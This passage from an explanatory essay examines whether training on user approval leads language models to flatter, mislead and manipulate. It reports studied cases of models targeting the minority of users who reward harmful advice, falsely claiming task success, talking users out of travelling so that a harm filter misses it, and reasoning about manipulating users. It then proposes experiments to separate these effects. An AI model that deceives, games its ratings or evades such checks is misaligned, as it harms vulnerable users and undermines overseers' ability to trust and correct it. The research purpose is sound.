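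A maximiser would single out such a small group because doing so raises its total reward. Suppose 98 users in 100 give +1 for good advice and −1 for encouragement, and the other two do the reverse. Giving everyone good advice earns 98 − 2 = 96, encouraging everyone earns −96, and giving each user the response they prefer earns 100. Singling out the two users adds only 4 points, but the model still learned to do it in training. This barely changes the model's average behaviour, so a developer who looked only at averages could easily miss it.

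Existing tests for flattery and offensive language did not reliably detect the harmful behaviour. The most harmful models often scored about the same as before training, and when only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations rewarded harm, the scores did not change at all.

The safeguards were only partly successful. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data had little effect on the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, the learner stopped claiming false successes and instead talked users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The second model had more trouble recognising this as harmful.

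The learner had only one or two turns in each conversation, so many of its tricks, such as claiming a false success, were one-step hacks, which MONA doesn't prevent. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. These experiments therefore provide little evidence of long-term manipulation.

The results support some parts of the strongest claim better than others. The therapy experiment shows that a model can learn to recognise people who reward bad advice. The smoking advice comes closest to changing the rater, because it influenced what users did and therefore how they felt when they next gave a rating. But the researchers programmed the simulated users to enjoy the risky step, and they admit that this is unrealistic. The users also came to the learner whatever it did, so it could not drive away a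 critic, as Cederborg's unpleasant robot does.

The main weakness is that a language model stood in for real users, and it may approve of things that people would reject. The researchers reply that only a small minority of real users would need to behave this way, which is plausible. But it is unknown whether such people press the thumbs buttons often enough and give the model being trained enough clues about themselves.

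Paid raters are harder for a model to target than users, because it normally knows nothing about the individual rater and can learn only what works on raters in general. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by contrast, came from people who had been talking to the model, sometimes with its memory of earlier conversations switched on.

### Other explanations

Released models probably flatter partly because they imitate people, who often flatter each other in writing. Surveys of these models can't separate this effect from that of approval training. But imitation doesn't explain why flattery increases during training on a reward that favours it, or decreases on one that doesn't. In Shapira and colleagues' account, models learn to flatter by imitation, and approval training then makes flattery more or less common.

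Misleading answers are partly explained by weak raters, since a careful expert would reject many of the arguments that fooled people who had only three minutes. But the raters were the same kind of people with the same time limit before and after training, so their weakness explains why they made so many mistakes at the start, not why they made more at the end. The increase came from the change in the model's answers.

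All these effects could also appear in systems that have no aim to deceive. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more probable, and in the question task the learner usually lacked the information needed to identify its answer as wrong. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of an aim by asking their trained model to write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes also proposed manipulating the user for the user's own benefit. This evidence is ambiguous because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer.

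Whether a system had an aim in giving a false answer matters for predicting what it will do next, though it makes no difference to the person who accepts the answer. A system that has only picked up a habit of inventing statistics will keep inventing them even when its rater can check. But if it has learned to say whatever the current rater will accept, it will stop when the rater can check and start again when the rater is less careful.

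### An experiment to separate them

For GPT-4o, OpenAI could run the most useful test by retraining the April 2025 model with every change except the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. If the new version flattered users just as much, that signal did not cause the flattery.

A wider experiment would begin with questions that a model answers correctly when it has the source and no approval is at stake, so that wrong answers after training would not be due to ignorance. Researchers would train five copies of the model. The first would only imitate good answers, and the second would be rewarded for verified correctness. The other three would be trained on approval, one from hurried people, one from people with time and good tools, and one from simulated people. New raters would then judge the work of all five under the same time limit.

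If the copy trained to imitate misled people as often as the copies trained on approval, approval training would not be the cause. If only the copy trained on approval from hurried raters misled people, giving raters better conditions would be enough to fix the problem. If only the copy trained on approval from simulated raters did, the earlier results on manipulation would be weak evidence about real users.

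The researchers could test for something like an aim by telling each trained copy that its next rater had either read the source carefully or only glanced at it. If the model made false claims mainly to the careless rater, that would show it was using what it knew about people to choose what to tell them. An equal number of false claims to both raters would suggest a habit.

Finally, the raters would score a fixed set of answers by other writers before and after talking to one of the copies. If their scores shifted towards that copy's style or opinions, the copy would have changed the raters as well as pleased them. Some copies could be rewarded only for their immediate ratings, and others for later ratings too. If the second group shifted their raters' scores further, that would be the first good evidence from real people that a system had learned to change its raters because doing so earned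 it higher ratings.
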